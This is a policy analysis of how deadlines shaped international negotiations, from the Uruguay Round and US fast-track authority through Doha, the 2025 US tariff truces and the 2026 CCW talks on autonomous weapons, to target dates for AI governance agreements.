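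Few delegates had expected to finish in Brussels. SUNS (1990), a bulletin on the talks, reported that in late November the Philippines, speaking for Asian delegations, said they no longer had "illusions" of formally concluding there. The journalist Chakravarthi Raghavan thought the GATT secretariat and the major trading powers had each spent weeks planning to stage a crisis at the meeting (Raghavan 1990, *Uruguay Round*). If so, they lost control of it. On 7 December the ministers adjourned indefinitely. Their chairman, having concluded that they needed more time, left GATT's director-general, Arthur Dunkel, to consult governments (SUNS 1990, *MTN End Depends on Dunkel Consultations, Mandated Evaluation*).

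The old GATT rules still applied, so no country's exports suffered directly from the failure. Officials kept working, and in December 1991 Dunkel produced a draft agreement that was complete except for each country's list of tariff cuts and services commitments. Several more target dates passed. In November 1992 the United States and the European Community settled most of their farm dispute in the Blair House accord.

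### How fast track works

The US Constitution gives Congress power over tariffs and foreign trade, but only the president can negotiate. If Congress could rewrite a finished deal, other governments would have to bargain twice. In the 1960s it refused to carry out parts of a trade deal that went beyond tariffs. The Trade Act of 1974 dealt with this problem through a procedure known as fast track and later as trade promotion authority, which Beth (1997), in *Fast Track for Trade Agreements*, explained in detail:

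1. Congress authorises the president to sign trade agreements before a set date and lists the goals it wants the negotiators to pursue.
2. The president notifies Congress at least 90 days before signing, and consults its committees in the meantime. For the Uruguay Round, Congress raised this to 120 days.
3. The president signs before the authority expires, then sends Congress the text with a bill to put it into effect.
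4. Committees have 45 days of session to consider the bill. After that it leaves them automatically.
5. Each house debates the bill for up to 20 hours and votes yes or no. Nobody can amend it.

Congress can approve a trade agreement by a simple majority in each house, whereas a treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate. The procedure that guarantees a vote without amendments is permanent law, but the authority to use it expires. If the president signs even a day after it expires, Congress can still approve the agreement, but it can also amend the implementing bill or ignore it.

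### Three expiry dates

The authority came up against the Uruguay Round three times.

| Sign before | Last day for notice | State of the talks | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June 1991 | 2 March 1991 | Ministers had just failed in Brussels | The president asked for two more years and neither house objected |
| 1 June 1993 | 2 March 1993 | Draft text and Blair House accord in hand | The authority lapsed, and Congress renewed it a month later |
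| 16 April 1994 | 15 December 1993 | Disputes remained over services, rice and films | Negotiators finished on 15 December |

The president's trade negotiating authority was therefore due to expire soon after the Brussels target, but governments had good reason to expect an extension. The Congressional Research Service's *Trade Promotion Authority (TPA) and the Role of Congress in Trade Policy* (2015) records that the 1988 law let the president request one, which took effect unless the House or Senate voted against it. Members of Congress proposed resolutions to block the extension, but these failed.

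The 1993 renewal was narrower, covering only the Uruguay Round. *Public Law 103-49* (1993) set 15 December as the last day for giving notice of an agreement. The Senate Finance Committee's *Providing Authority for the President to Enter into Trade Agreements* (1993) recommended the renewal so that the president could make "a final attempt" to conclude the round. GATT's negotiating committee then adopted 15 December as the deadline for the whole round.

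This made delay risky for every participant. After that date, Congress could have amended whatever the others had signed, so a government that held out for one more clause could lose the concessions it had already won from the United States. In the terms of the earlier worked example, every participant's disagreement outcome worsened on the same day, and no delegation in Geneva could move the date.

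Congress might have extended the authority again. The renewal had passed the House by 295 to 126 and the Senate by 76 to 16, which doesn't suggest that members were tired of the talks. But a long lapse was a real risk. After the authority expired in April 1994, Congress did not grant it again until 2002, and the House voted it down in 1998 by 243 to 180. Congress may have found it easier to refuse because no trade round was under way in those years.

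The law was also a little looser than the negotiators' deadline. *US Fast Track Deadline* (Raghavan, 1993) quotes an unnamed Washington expert who pointed out that only a notice was due on 15 December, not the agreement. The expert said Congress would still insist on seeing the final deal early in the new year, because earlier administrations had abused the gap between notice and final deal. Negotiators did use some of this room to finish a few details on tariffs and services several weeks later.

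### The last days in Geneva

In his memoir of the final six months, *How We Created the WTO* (2015), the chief American negotiator, John Schmidt, writes that nobody could have finished talks of that size without a definite date. He thought 15 December was far enough away to be feasible but too close to allow delay. If the date had been in January or February, he believed, everyone would have gone home for Christmas and lost momentum.

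His account of the Japanese rice market is a reason for some caution about last-minute deals. Japan had banned rice imports but privately agreed, weeks before the end of the talks, to allow some. Its foreign minister still flew to Geneva for a final weekend of negotiations, which all sides staged for the television cameras. On 13 December the prime minister, Morihiro Hosokawa, told the Japanese public that last-ditch efforts had failed and the country had to give way. The deadline gave Hosokawa an excuse for a concession he had already made, although judging by the public dates alone, it would appear to have produced the concession. To a government that answers to farmers, such an excuse may be just as useful as pressure to reach a deal.

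Other concessions did come late, and the United States made some of them. To settle a dispute over Japanese rice imports, Schmidt dropped, without authority, an American demand for lower Japanese tariffs on wood. In the early hours of 14 December, the European Union refused to end limits on American films and television programmes. The head of the American film industry's association wanted Clinton to abandon the round over this, but Clinton went ahead. On the last morning, many countries still had formal reservations about parts of the text. Schmidt proposed that they all drop their reservations on condition that the new "Multilateral Trade Organization" be renamed the World Trade Organization (WTO), and they agreed.

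The farm dispute that had broken up the Brussels meeting was mostly settled before the final date was set, which explains the difference between 1990 and 1993 better than confidence does. Pinfari found that time pressure worked in peace talks when mediators applied it to a narrow deadlock, and by late 1993 the remaining disputes were narrow enough. Schmidt attributed the difference mainly to confidence, saying that the United States, Europe and Japan were all prosperous and growing in 1993. This is doubtful, because much of Europe was in recession that year, and when Clinton signed the fast-track renewal in July he said the world economy "crucially needed" the boost (Clinton 1993, *Statement on Signing Legislation Extending Fast Track Procedures*).

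The Uruguay Round counts as step 4 on the scale, since it finished three years after its first target date. The extra time improved the agreement. According to the WTO's history, negotiators got further on services and intellectual property than they could have in 1990, and they might not have created the WTO if the round had ended then. They still postponed some subjects, including parts of financial services and telecommunications, and promised new talks on agriculture and services by 2000.

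### The Doha Round

Those talks became part of the next round, which ministers launched in Doha, Qatar, in November 2001. The WTO's *Ministerial Declaration* (2001) set interim deadlines. By 31 March 2003, members were to make their first offers on services and settle the formulas for cutting farm tariffs and subsidies. They were to agree on changes to the dispute system by May. They missed the farm and dispute-system deadlines, and many did not make a services offer on time.

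In September 2003 ministers met in Cancún, Mexico. The Doha declaration required them to decide there, by "explicit consensus", how to negotiate on four new subjects, including investment and competition. Any member could refuse, and many developing countries did. Brazil, India and others had also formed a group to oppose a farm proposal from the United States and the EU. The meeting ended without an agreement.

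The Doha round missed its deadline of 1 January 2005, and in December 2005 ministers in Hong Kong resolved to conclude it in 2006, according to the WTO's *Doha Work Programme* (2005). The director-general, Pascal Lamy, said they had put the round "back on track after a period of hibernation", as reported in Scoop's *Ministers Agree On Declaration That ‘Puts Round Back On Track’*. In July 2006 he suspended the talks because six of the largest members could not agree on farm subsidies and tariffs.

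Talks resumed in early 2007, too late to use the American authority, which expired on 1 July that year. Ministers tried again without it in Geneva in July 2008. After nine days they were close to agreement on 18 of the 20 subjects on Lamy's list. They could not agree on the 19th, a rule letting developing countries raise farm tariffs when imports surged. India and China wanted the rule to be easy to use, while the United States wanted to protect its farmers' exports.

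Members have since agreed on a few parts of the programme, such as simplifying customs procedures in 2013. At their 2015 conference in Nairobi, they recorded that some still supported the Doha mandate and others did not. They have not set a new deadline to replace the ones they missed.

### Why the same law did not work twice

The approaching expiry of US trade promotion authority in 2007 produced agreements, though not in the WTO. American and South Korean negotiators finished a trade agreement in early April, just in time for the 90-day notice, and signed it on 30 June, the last day allowed. Peru, Colombia and Panama also signed deals before the authority expired. When two governments wanted an agreement, they could respond to the deadline much as the GATT's members had in 1993.

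One explanation for Doha's failure is that more countries had a say. Schmidt counted 116 participants in 1993, and WTO's *Doha Declarations* (2014) gives 146 members for June 2003. The increase alone can't explain much. If each state independently has a 99% chance of accepting a text, as assumed earlier, the chance that all of them accept it falls only from 31% with 116 states to 23% with 146. The larger change was that more countries had the power to refuse a text the Americans and Europeans had settled between themselves. China joined in December 2001, and Brazil and India led a group with enough trade that the rest could no longer be expected to follow.

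The 2001 declaration also tied the talks into one package, so members could conclude the farm talks only along with the rest of the agenda. The Uruguay Round had the same rule, and Schmidt thought it had helped. Japan opened its rice market partly because it wanted protection for its patents, and India accepted the patent rules partly because the United States was opening its textile market. Members had less to exchange in the Doha Round. Rich countries had already obtained the patent and services rules, and they now wanted developing countries to lower industrial tariffs in return for farm reforms that farmers in rich countries opposed. A package gives each member something to gain if its parts are valuable enough, but otherwise a dispute over one part can hold up the rest.

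The consequences of failing to agree probably mattered most. In 1993 a country that rejected the package stood to lose existing rights as well as the new benefits, because the United States and the EU were going to leave the old GATT for the new organisation and would owe nothing under the old rules to countries that stayed behind. In 2008 members could reject a deal and still keep everything they had won in 1993, including a court-like system for settling disputes. Many were also negotiating regional agreements, which made the WTO talks less important to them.

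The lapse of the US government's authority to promise an unamended vote in Congress must have made a Doha deal harder, since other governments had reason to withhold their final offers, but it does not seem to have been the main obstacle. The 2008 ministerial talks broke down over farm imports, not the powers of Congress. Congress renewed the authority for six years in 2015, on terms that would have covered a Doha agreement, and the round did not revive.

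Fast track had also become less reliable by then. When President George W. Bush sent Congress the Colombian agreement in 2008, the House voted 224 to 195 to suspend the time limits. Congress did not approve the Colombian, Panamanian and South Korean agreements until October 2011, and it obtained changes to the South Korean one after its signature. Either house can change its own rules at any time, so the procedure depends on members wanting to keep it.

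### The fisheries agreement

Many governments subsidise fishing fleets, which encourages overfishing. In the Doha declaration, WTO members agreed to "clarify and improve" the rules on these subsidies. In 2015 UN members adopted development goals that included prohibiting the most harmful fishing subsidies by 2020. WTO members missed that date and adopted an agreement on 17 June 2022, at a conference they had extended by almost two days.

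The agreement bans subsidies for illegal fishing, for fishing overfished stocks (except for measures to rebuild them) and for fishing on parts of the high seas that no regional body manages. Members could not agree on the subsidies that help build oversized fleets, which were the largest part of the problem, and left them for further talks. The agreement is therefore at step 4, and its content is thin.

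The agreement entered into force on 15 September 2025, after two-thirds of the members had accepted it. Under an unusual clause, it will end in September 2029 if members have not adopted comprehensive rules by then, unless they decide otherwise. This deadline differs from the 1993 one because a government that dislikes limits on its fleet would be better off if the agreement lapsed.

### The tariff dates of 2025

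Donald Trump's trade deadlines were ultimatums, because the other side faced a penalty for missing them. On 2 April 2025 he announced a tariff of 10% on most imports and higher rates for about 60 trading partners. The higher rates took effect on 9 April, and that day he paused them for 90 days for everyone except China. His trade adviser, Peter Navarro, spoke of making "90 deals in 90 days".

Two days before the tariff pause ran out on 9 July, Trump moved the date to 1 August. By then he had announced outline deals with Britain and Vietnam and a truce with China. By 1 August he had added Indonesia, the Philippines, Japan, South Korea, Pakistan and the EU, for a total of eight deals. On 31 July he set new rates of between 10% and 41% for dozens of countries, starting on 7 August.

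None of the eight was a binding trade treaty. The British and American governments stated in their text that it was not legally binding. Vietnam and the United States did not publish a joint text until October. The EU's deal, published in August, included $750 billion of American energy purchases, although the European Commission cannot order companies to buy anything. Japan and the United States gave different descriptions of a promised $550 billion in Japanese investment. These were at best thin agreements that left the details to later talks.

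The threat of tariffs still got governments to negotiate much faster than any WTO target date had. Countries that sold a lot to the United States would be badly hurt if talks failed, and a 15% tariff looked acceptable beside the 25% or 30% in Trump's letters. But Trump moved the deadline from April to July to August, which gave governments reason to doubt each new date, and outline agreements made in a few weeks were easy to reopen. American courts have since ruled the tariffs invalid because Trump imposed them under an emergency powers law, and his administration has said it will replace them under a different one. Governments that made concessions to avoid the original tariffs may have to bargain again.

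### The truce between the United States and China

China retaliated in April 2025, and within days the United States had raised its new tariffs on China to 145% and China had raised its new tariffs on the United States to 125%. The two countries reached a truce in Geneva on 12 May and have extended it three times.

| Agreed | New expiry date | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May 2025, Geneva | 12 August 2025 | 90 days |
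| 11 August 2025 | 10 November 2025 | 90 days |
| 30 October 2025, Busan | 10 November 2026 | One year |
| 23 September 2026, Washington | 10 January 2027 | Two months |

The most dangerous moment came before the Busan extension. In early October 2025, China announced wide export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff from 1 November. When he met Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea, both sides suspended these measures and the United States halved one of its tariffs.

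Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the 2026 extension seven weeks before the deadline, after meeting China's vice-premier, He Lifeng. He said they were exploring "a bigger deal" but did not promise one by the new date (ChinaTechNews, *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10*, 2026). He also said China was meeting its commitment to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans but falling short on other farm products. Trump and Xi, who were also discussing a dialogue on AI, agreed in Washington that week to talk about reciprocal tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods (The Straits Times, *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks*, 2026). A Reuters report put the package at $60 billion, which fits if each side would cut tariffs on $30 billion.

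The package was unfinished when the truce came due in November. On 9 November, a day before the truce was due to expire, China kept its 24% additional tariff suspended and its 10% tariff in place. It also extended its suspension of port fees and of measures against American companies, and its waivers on exports of some critical minerals, according to *China Extends US Trade Truce by Two Months* (2026), a Reuters report carried by gCaptain. Washington extended its own suspensions, according to Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. China's tariff commission said it would adjust its measures if the United States introduced replacement tariffs, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of 24 pct additional tariff on U.S. goods* (2026).

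The truce resembles the interim deal in the Iran talks because it restrains both governments while they negotiate. Each can seriously damage the other, so neither wants the truce to lapse, and they give up little by extending it. The expiry dates have therefore led to extensions but, so far, no settlement. A two-month extension may be an attempt to restore some pressure, although Bessent said Washington was also open to continuing the existing arrangement.

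Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, and the talks ended with no tariff changes, according to China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026). Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) named the unfinished tariff deal and new American curbs on AI chips among the threats to the truce.

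## Autonomous weapons and the 2026 target

Unlike the truce between Trump and Xi, which the two can extend whenever they both want to, a CCW decision requires that none of the convention's 128 members object. In October 2023, Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), called on governments to conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. By the end of November 2026, governments had not agreed to negotiate one. At a review conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November, they agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, without deciding whether it would be binding.

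### What the talks are about

The laws of war require attackers to tell soldiers from civilians and to call off an attack that would do excessive harm to civilians. When a weapon picks its own targets, there may be nobody making those judgements at the moment of attack. Supporters of a treaty want rules that keep a person in control and make someone answerable for mistakes. Opponents reply that existing law binds whoever launches the weapon.

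Activists say armed drones that can strike on their own have already appeared in a few conflicts, though not in large numbers, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). In Ukraine, both sides have used AI to help drones with surveillance, targeting and attack, according to Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren’t Waiting*.

The CCW, which states adopted in 1980, is a general treaty with five separate protocols for particular weapons. In 1995 its members banned blinding lasers before armies had made much use of them, and supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty would most like to repeat that precedent. The newest protocol, on unexploded munitions left behind by wars, dates from 2003.

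CCW members first discussed autonomous weapons in 2014. At their 2016 review conference they set up a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all members, which has met every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Before the 2021 review conference, Russia and other opponents blocked the group from submitting a report on its work. The conference could agree only on ten more days of talks in 2022, according to Arms Control Today's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*.

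### Two dates in one year

The 2023 appeal set a target date, but a month later the CCW's members gave the expert group a much smaller task, to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The last phrase meant that the group would not decide whether the instrument should be binding. The group's report would go to the review conference of November 2026, which became the effective deadline.

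ABC News, which carried the Associated Press report, later called Guterres's date a deadline for launching negotiations, although the 2023 appeal had asked governments to conclude them by then. By the autumn of 2026, governments could still start negotiations before the deadline but no longer had time to conclude them.

The members did little to speed up the talks. Their annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. Delegates skipped the general debate and set the dates of the expert group's last two sessions. But support for negotiations was growing. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's draft. By August 2026 more than 70 countries were ready, including 66 CCW members, just over half of the membership, according to a briefing from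 the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026).

### The September report

The expert group opened its final session on 31 August 2026. Its chairman, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told delegates that their time had run out and that "the responsibility to deliver rests squarely on your shoulders", according to a UN transcript (2026). The delegates negotiated late into the last night and adopted a report by consensus on 4 September.

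Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, complained that three years of work had been "substantially diluted in the last hours", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva*. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report left out some of the group's progress but was still a sufficient basis for negotiations.

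The definition of a lethal autonomous weapon shows how the group reached consensus. The December draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defined such a weapon as a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and other technology. The final report instead describes a combination "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. In den Bosch said the new words meant the same thing but avoided a term that delegations might understand differently.

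The legal scholar Aurel Sari doubted this in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). A military weather station may send data to a missile battery that could fire without it. The old wording did not make the station part of the weapon, but the new wording might, and governments might then have to review the station's legality as they do for new weapons. In this respect, the last-minute change made the definition broader and less clear.

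Another part of the definition is narrower, covering only weapons that can engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Read literally, it leaves out a system that could only wound people. At the September 2025 session, China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Ukraine and the United States wanted to keep the word "lethal", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*.

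Some governments accepted the report but rejected what its supporters hoped to do with it. According to the UN transcript, Türkiye's delegate said that the report's references to control and human judgement created no new legal standards, and that the group's work should be neither a step towards a binding instrument nor the basis for one.

### One year or two

In October 2026 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations, with a draft protocol ready in 2027. On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee at the review conference, circulated a compromise. It called for 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol by 2028, as Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

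Schialer's timetable was a year longer but added only five days of negotiation. The extra time would mostly have gone to work in capitals between sessions. That might have helped governments that still needed to settle their positions, but it would also have given opponents another year to wait. Stop Killer Robots wanted a strict one-year limit. It also urged states to reject any mandate that did not specify a protocol as the outcome, calling such a mandate "a meaningless waste of resources".

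On 29 October the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against.

This vote overstates support for a treaty, because an "instrument" need not be binding. By the middle of the review conference, the Stop Killer Robots campaign put the number of supporters at 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist, a legal news site, used a looser standard, describing the 98 as "supporting or open to" negotiating a binding instrument. Even so, most of the governments taking part seem to have been willing to negotiate a treaty.

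### What the governments wanted

Russia preferred open-ended discussions to negotiations, and voluntary guidelines to a protocol. It argued that the laws of war already govern autonomous weapons. In an earlier working paper, it had argued that the expert group had to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests and keep working by consensus.

The United States also favoured voluntary norms. American and Israeli officials argued at earlier sessions that autonomy can make attacks more accurate and so spare civilians. This may be true of some systems, and it is a good reason not to ban all autonomous weapons, but most treaty supporters want to ban only some and regulate the rest. At the September 2025 session, several delegations stressed that including a weapon in the definition would not in itself prohibit it.

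Arms Control Today attributed the two countries' resistance to a different reason, their ambitious plans to add such weapons to their arsenals. This is compatible with the reasons they gave, since a government that expects to rely on a weapon has good cause to prefer general rules that let it judge its own conduct. Compliance with new rules would also be difficult to check, because the same drone may or may not need an operator's approval for each strike, depending on its software.

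China was not among the five countries that voted against the UN resolution. In 2018 it said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but not on developing them. However, its definition covered only weapons that, among other things, nobody could stop once they had started, and few armies would want such weapons.

The seven sponsors and most other governments argued that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. The ICRC wanted binding rules to preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force, and Stop Killer Robots wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, speaking for the sponsors, said that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

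### The week in Geneva

The trouble began before the conference opened, when members held annual meetings on 12 and 13 November on two existing protocols, covering mines and unexploded munitions. Russia refused to accept the agendas unless observer organisations spoke only at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner". It also wanted an assurance that all observers would have to stop if any member complained of a breach. Both meetings ended without adopting an agenda, according to Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026).

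Russia objected mainly to the European Union, an observer since 1995 that had often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Ireland, speaking as holder of the EU presidency, called the conditions "a prospective veto" over what observers could say. The United States and Britain also objected to the conditions, so Washington did not support Russia on everything that week.

The Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni opened the review conference on Monday 16 November, and Russia also blocked its agenda, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The conference had only five days, so the dispute used up time that only the treaty's supporters needed. Delegates still reached the main subject, and on Tuesday Pakistan said that the conference faced "one defining decision" for the convention's credibility. A clear majority backed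 Schialer's two-year plan early in the week, and about a dozen states supported the one-year deadline.

The delegates then bargained over the mandate behind closed doors. The most detailed account is by Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors. The table tracks the text as he describes it.

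| When | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Schialer's draft, 23 October | Negotiate | A protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", mostly restating existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate | A protocol, then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
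| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | Elaborate | An instrument |

Nobody seemed to know what a "framework protocol" was, since the CCW is itself a framework with protocols attached. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that he had no instructions from Moscow to accept "negotiations" of any kind. On Friday night the majority made repeated concessions to win over Russia and the United States. One version included a "presumption" that the instrument would be a protocol, but the next dropped it. Russia reportedly still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" after 2:00 a.m., and both had been removed by 3:30.

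Under the final decision, the expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then, according to Jurist, recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol or something non-binding. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, blamed Russia for the failure to start formal negotiations, while Jurist blamed both Russia and the United States. Russia made the last objections, but the United States had also worked to weaken the text, according to Løvold.

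### Whether the date forced a decision

Supporters of target dates can point out that the group could not submit a report in 2021 but adopted one by consensus in 2026, on the last day of its last session. The mandates have also moved forward. In 2021 the conference told the group to elaborate possible measures. In 2023 the members asked for elements of an instrument, and in 2026 they asked for an instrument and named a year for it. Switzerland's foreign ministry called this a "significant step forward", and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that others would see the glass as half empty.

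But for 13 years members had avoided deciding whether to write binding rules, and the conference put the decision off again, until the drafting is over. The new deadline also commits members to very little, because a voluntary code of conduct in 2028 would satisfy the mandate and nothing happens automatically if there is no text.

The date probably explains why the members produced a common text in September, when they might otherwise have kept amending it. But the date did not make Russia or the United States accept terms they opposed. As with the biological weapons protocol, the two governments seem to have preferred no new rules to the proposed deal.

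### Whether the last hours helped the blocking states

The opposing view is that the deadline helped Russia and the United States. In both September and November, the text became weaker during the final night. The expert group's mandate ended with the review conference, so supporters risked losing the talks altogether if the conference ended without a decision. Because opponents could accept that outcome, supporters were under more pressure and made nearly all the concessions, as the earlier worked example would predict.

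The deadline did less damage to the text than the timing suggests. Russia and the United States had made their objections public long before Friday night, and delegates had already put the main parts of the mandate in square brackets by Thursday. If the Russian delegation had no authority to accept negotiations, another week in Geneva would not have helped unless Moscow changed its instructions. Most of the losses came from the veto, which exists with or without a deadline, though the deadline explains why the majority accepted them that night.

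Russia also made a concession by accepting an instrument and a target year for finishing it, when it could have let this meeting collapse as it had two others the week before. It may have worried that a complete failure would drive the majority to a forum where it had no veto. Belgium had warned in October that failing to adopt a treaty mandate would weaken confidence in the CCW. If that worry was Russia's reason, the threat of a change of forum did more than the date to get a result, but no public evidence settles the matter.

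The majority could have refused the 3:30 text and used the failure to justify starting talks elsewhere. Accepting it kept the major military powers in the discussion but also gave hesitant governments a reason to stay out of any rival process until 2028. Canada reportedly feared the same kind of competition during the landmine talks. The new date could therefore stall a treaty among willing states, even if it speeds up work inside the CCW.

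The 2026 target for a binding treaty counts as a miss on the scale. If members adopt a protocol at the end of 2028, it will be about two years late, which is step 4. The expert group met its own, less ambitious deadline with a thin text.

### Proposals to leave the CCW

Grete Herlofson, secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, said just before the conference that she would be "very surprised" if Russia and the United States accepted any legal limits in the CCW. She urged Norway and other countries to prepare a "parallel process", like those that produced the landmine and cluster munitions treaties. After the conference, Løvold also wrote that states serious about protecting people would have to seek rules elsewhere. Beatrice Fihn, who founded Lex International, said the decision meant "pushing the can down the road for two more years". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate and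 renewed its call for binding rules.

One possible route to a treaty outside the CCW is a conference convened by a group of willing governments. Governments in Latin America and Africa have issued regional statements calling for regulation and could be the first to join such a group. The other route is the General Assembly, which decides by vote and has adopted several resolutions encouraging talks on autonomous weapons. Türkiye and others insist that the subject belongs in the CCW, and any treaty made outside it would probably begin without Russia, the United States or Israel.

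The 163 votes of 29 October do not reliably show how many governments would negotiate without the military powers. The resolution asked the CCW to negotiate, so a government could have voted for it because it wanted those powers to take part. The First Committee voted three weeks before the conference, and the full Assembly normally takes up the committee's resolutions in December. To start its own talks, the Assembly would need a different resolution, with a mandate that does not depend on the CCW.

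## Target dates for wider AI agreements

The CCW's 2028 date applies only to weapons. Since 2022, governments, companies, campaigners and officials have set at least six dates for agreements or talks on AI more generally. Only the first came with a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

| Subject | Who set the date | Date | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI convention | Member governments | 15 November 2023 | Adopted in May 2024 |
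| Companies' safety frameworks | The companies | Paris summit, February 2025 | 12 of 20 published by March 2025 |
| International "red lines" for AI | More than 200 public figures | End of 2026 | Governments have not begun to negotiate |
| First US–China AI talks | The US Treasury Secretary | Four to eight weeks from May 2026 | Held in September |
| Next meeting of the US–China dialogue | The White House | "By November" 2026 | Not clear whether it took place |
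| Multilateral AI risk framework | The UN Secretary-General | November 2027 | Governments have not begun to negotiate |

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. At the start of 2022 its governments set up a committee on AI and asked it to complete a legal instrument by 15 November 2023. The committee's mandate ran until the end of 2024, so negotiators could continue for another year if they missed the target date.

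They settled the text in March 2024, and ministers adopted it on 17 May, six months late. That is step 3 on the scale, although the text is also thin on its most disputed point, whether to bind private companies. The United States, Canada, Japan and Israel took part in the talks as non-members, and several of these governments did not want a treaty that regulated companies directly. The compromise requires each government to apply the convention's principles to public bodies and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, it may apply the same obligations or deal with the risks another way. Governments also don't have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security.

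Ten parties, including the United States, Britain, Israel and the EU, signed the compromise convention on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. It enters into force about three months after five parties ratify it, at least three of them Council of Europe members. This condition is far easier to meet than the test ban's, which requires 44 listed states to ratify, and no single government can block the convention's entry into force. A year after the signing ceremony nobody had ratified it, so it could not have entered into force before 2026, more than two years after the committee's target date.

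### The frameworks that companies promised in Seoul

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, which was held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. In a safety framework, a company explains how it will measure severe risks from its models, what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and what it would do if a model reached that level. Four more companies joined later. The promise was voluntary and carried no penalty, but the Paris summit put pressure on companies to publish because journalists and governments could easily check who had done so.

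METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 published frameworks in March 2025. Several companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, published theirs in the days before the summit, as the deadline effect predicts. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before they made the promise in Seoul, so the deadline can explain at most nine of the 12.

The target date also led to some thin documents. Elon Musk's company xAI released a draft on the summit's opening day and said a revised version would follow within three months. It published that version in August 2025, about three months late. By then no summit was approaching, and the other companies had little reason to complain about a rival's document.

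### The call for red lines

On 22 September 2025, as world leaders gathered at the United Nations, more than 200 public figures urged governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on "red lines", things that AI should never do or be used to do. The signatories included former heads of state, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and a co-founder of OpenAI, and their examples were impersonating a human being and self-replication, according to The Verge's *A ‘global call for AI red lines’ sounds the alarm*. They wanted the red lines to be "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

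That standard is demanding, because neither a declaration of principles nor a treaty adopted but not yet in force would meet it. The signatories allowed 15 months, about as long as Axworthy gave for the landmine ban. Unlike him, they could not host a signing conference and could only ask governments to act.

Governments have continued to discuss the idea but have not negotiated on it. In July 2026 Guterres named red lines as one of four priorities for AI, along with safety, capacity and transparency, according to IISD. In September a group of leaders asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that could convene states when AI systems pass certain capability levels. It would give states a way to respond to red lines if governments ever defined them. Missing the end-of-year target has no legal consequences, and with less than four weeks left, governments were not close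 to an agreement.

### Washington and Beijing

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States and China had no official AI talks in the first 16 months of Trump's second term. Trump and Xi discussed guardrails for AI when Trump visited China in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). China's foreign ministry confirmed afterwards that the two governments would set up talks.

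Scott Bessent, who was to lead the talks with China for the United States, said that month that meetings could start "within the next four to eight weeks". He wanted the talks to stop powerful models from spreading to groups other than governments. In late July the two sides had still not set a date, and Chinese officials expected to need another month to decide which ministries would attend, according to AsiaOne's *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026). One person involved said that China wanted technical rather than political discussions. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology policy, expected the first meeting to agree only on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence).

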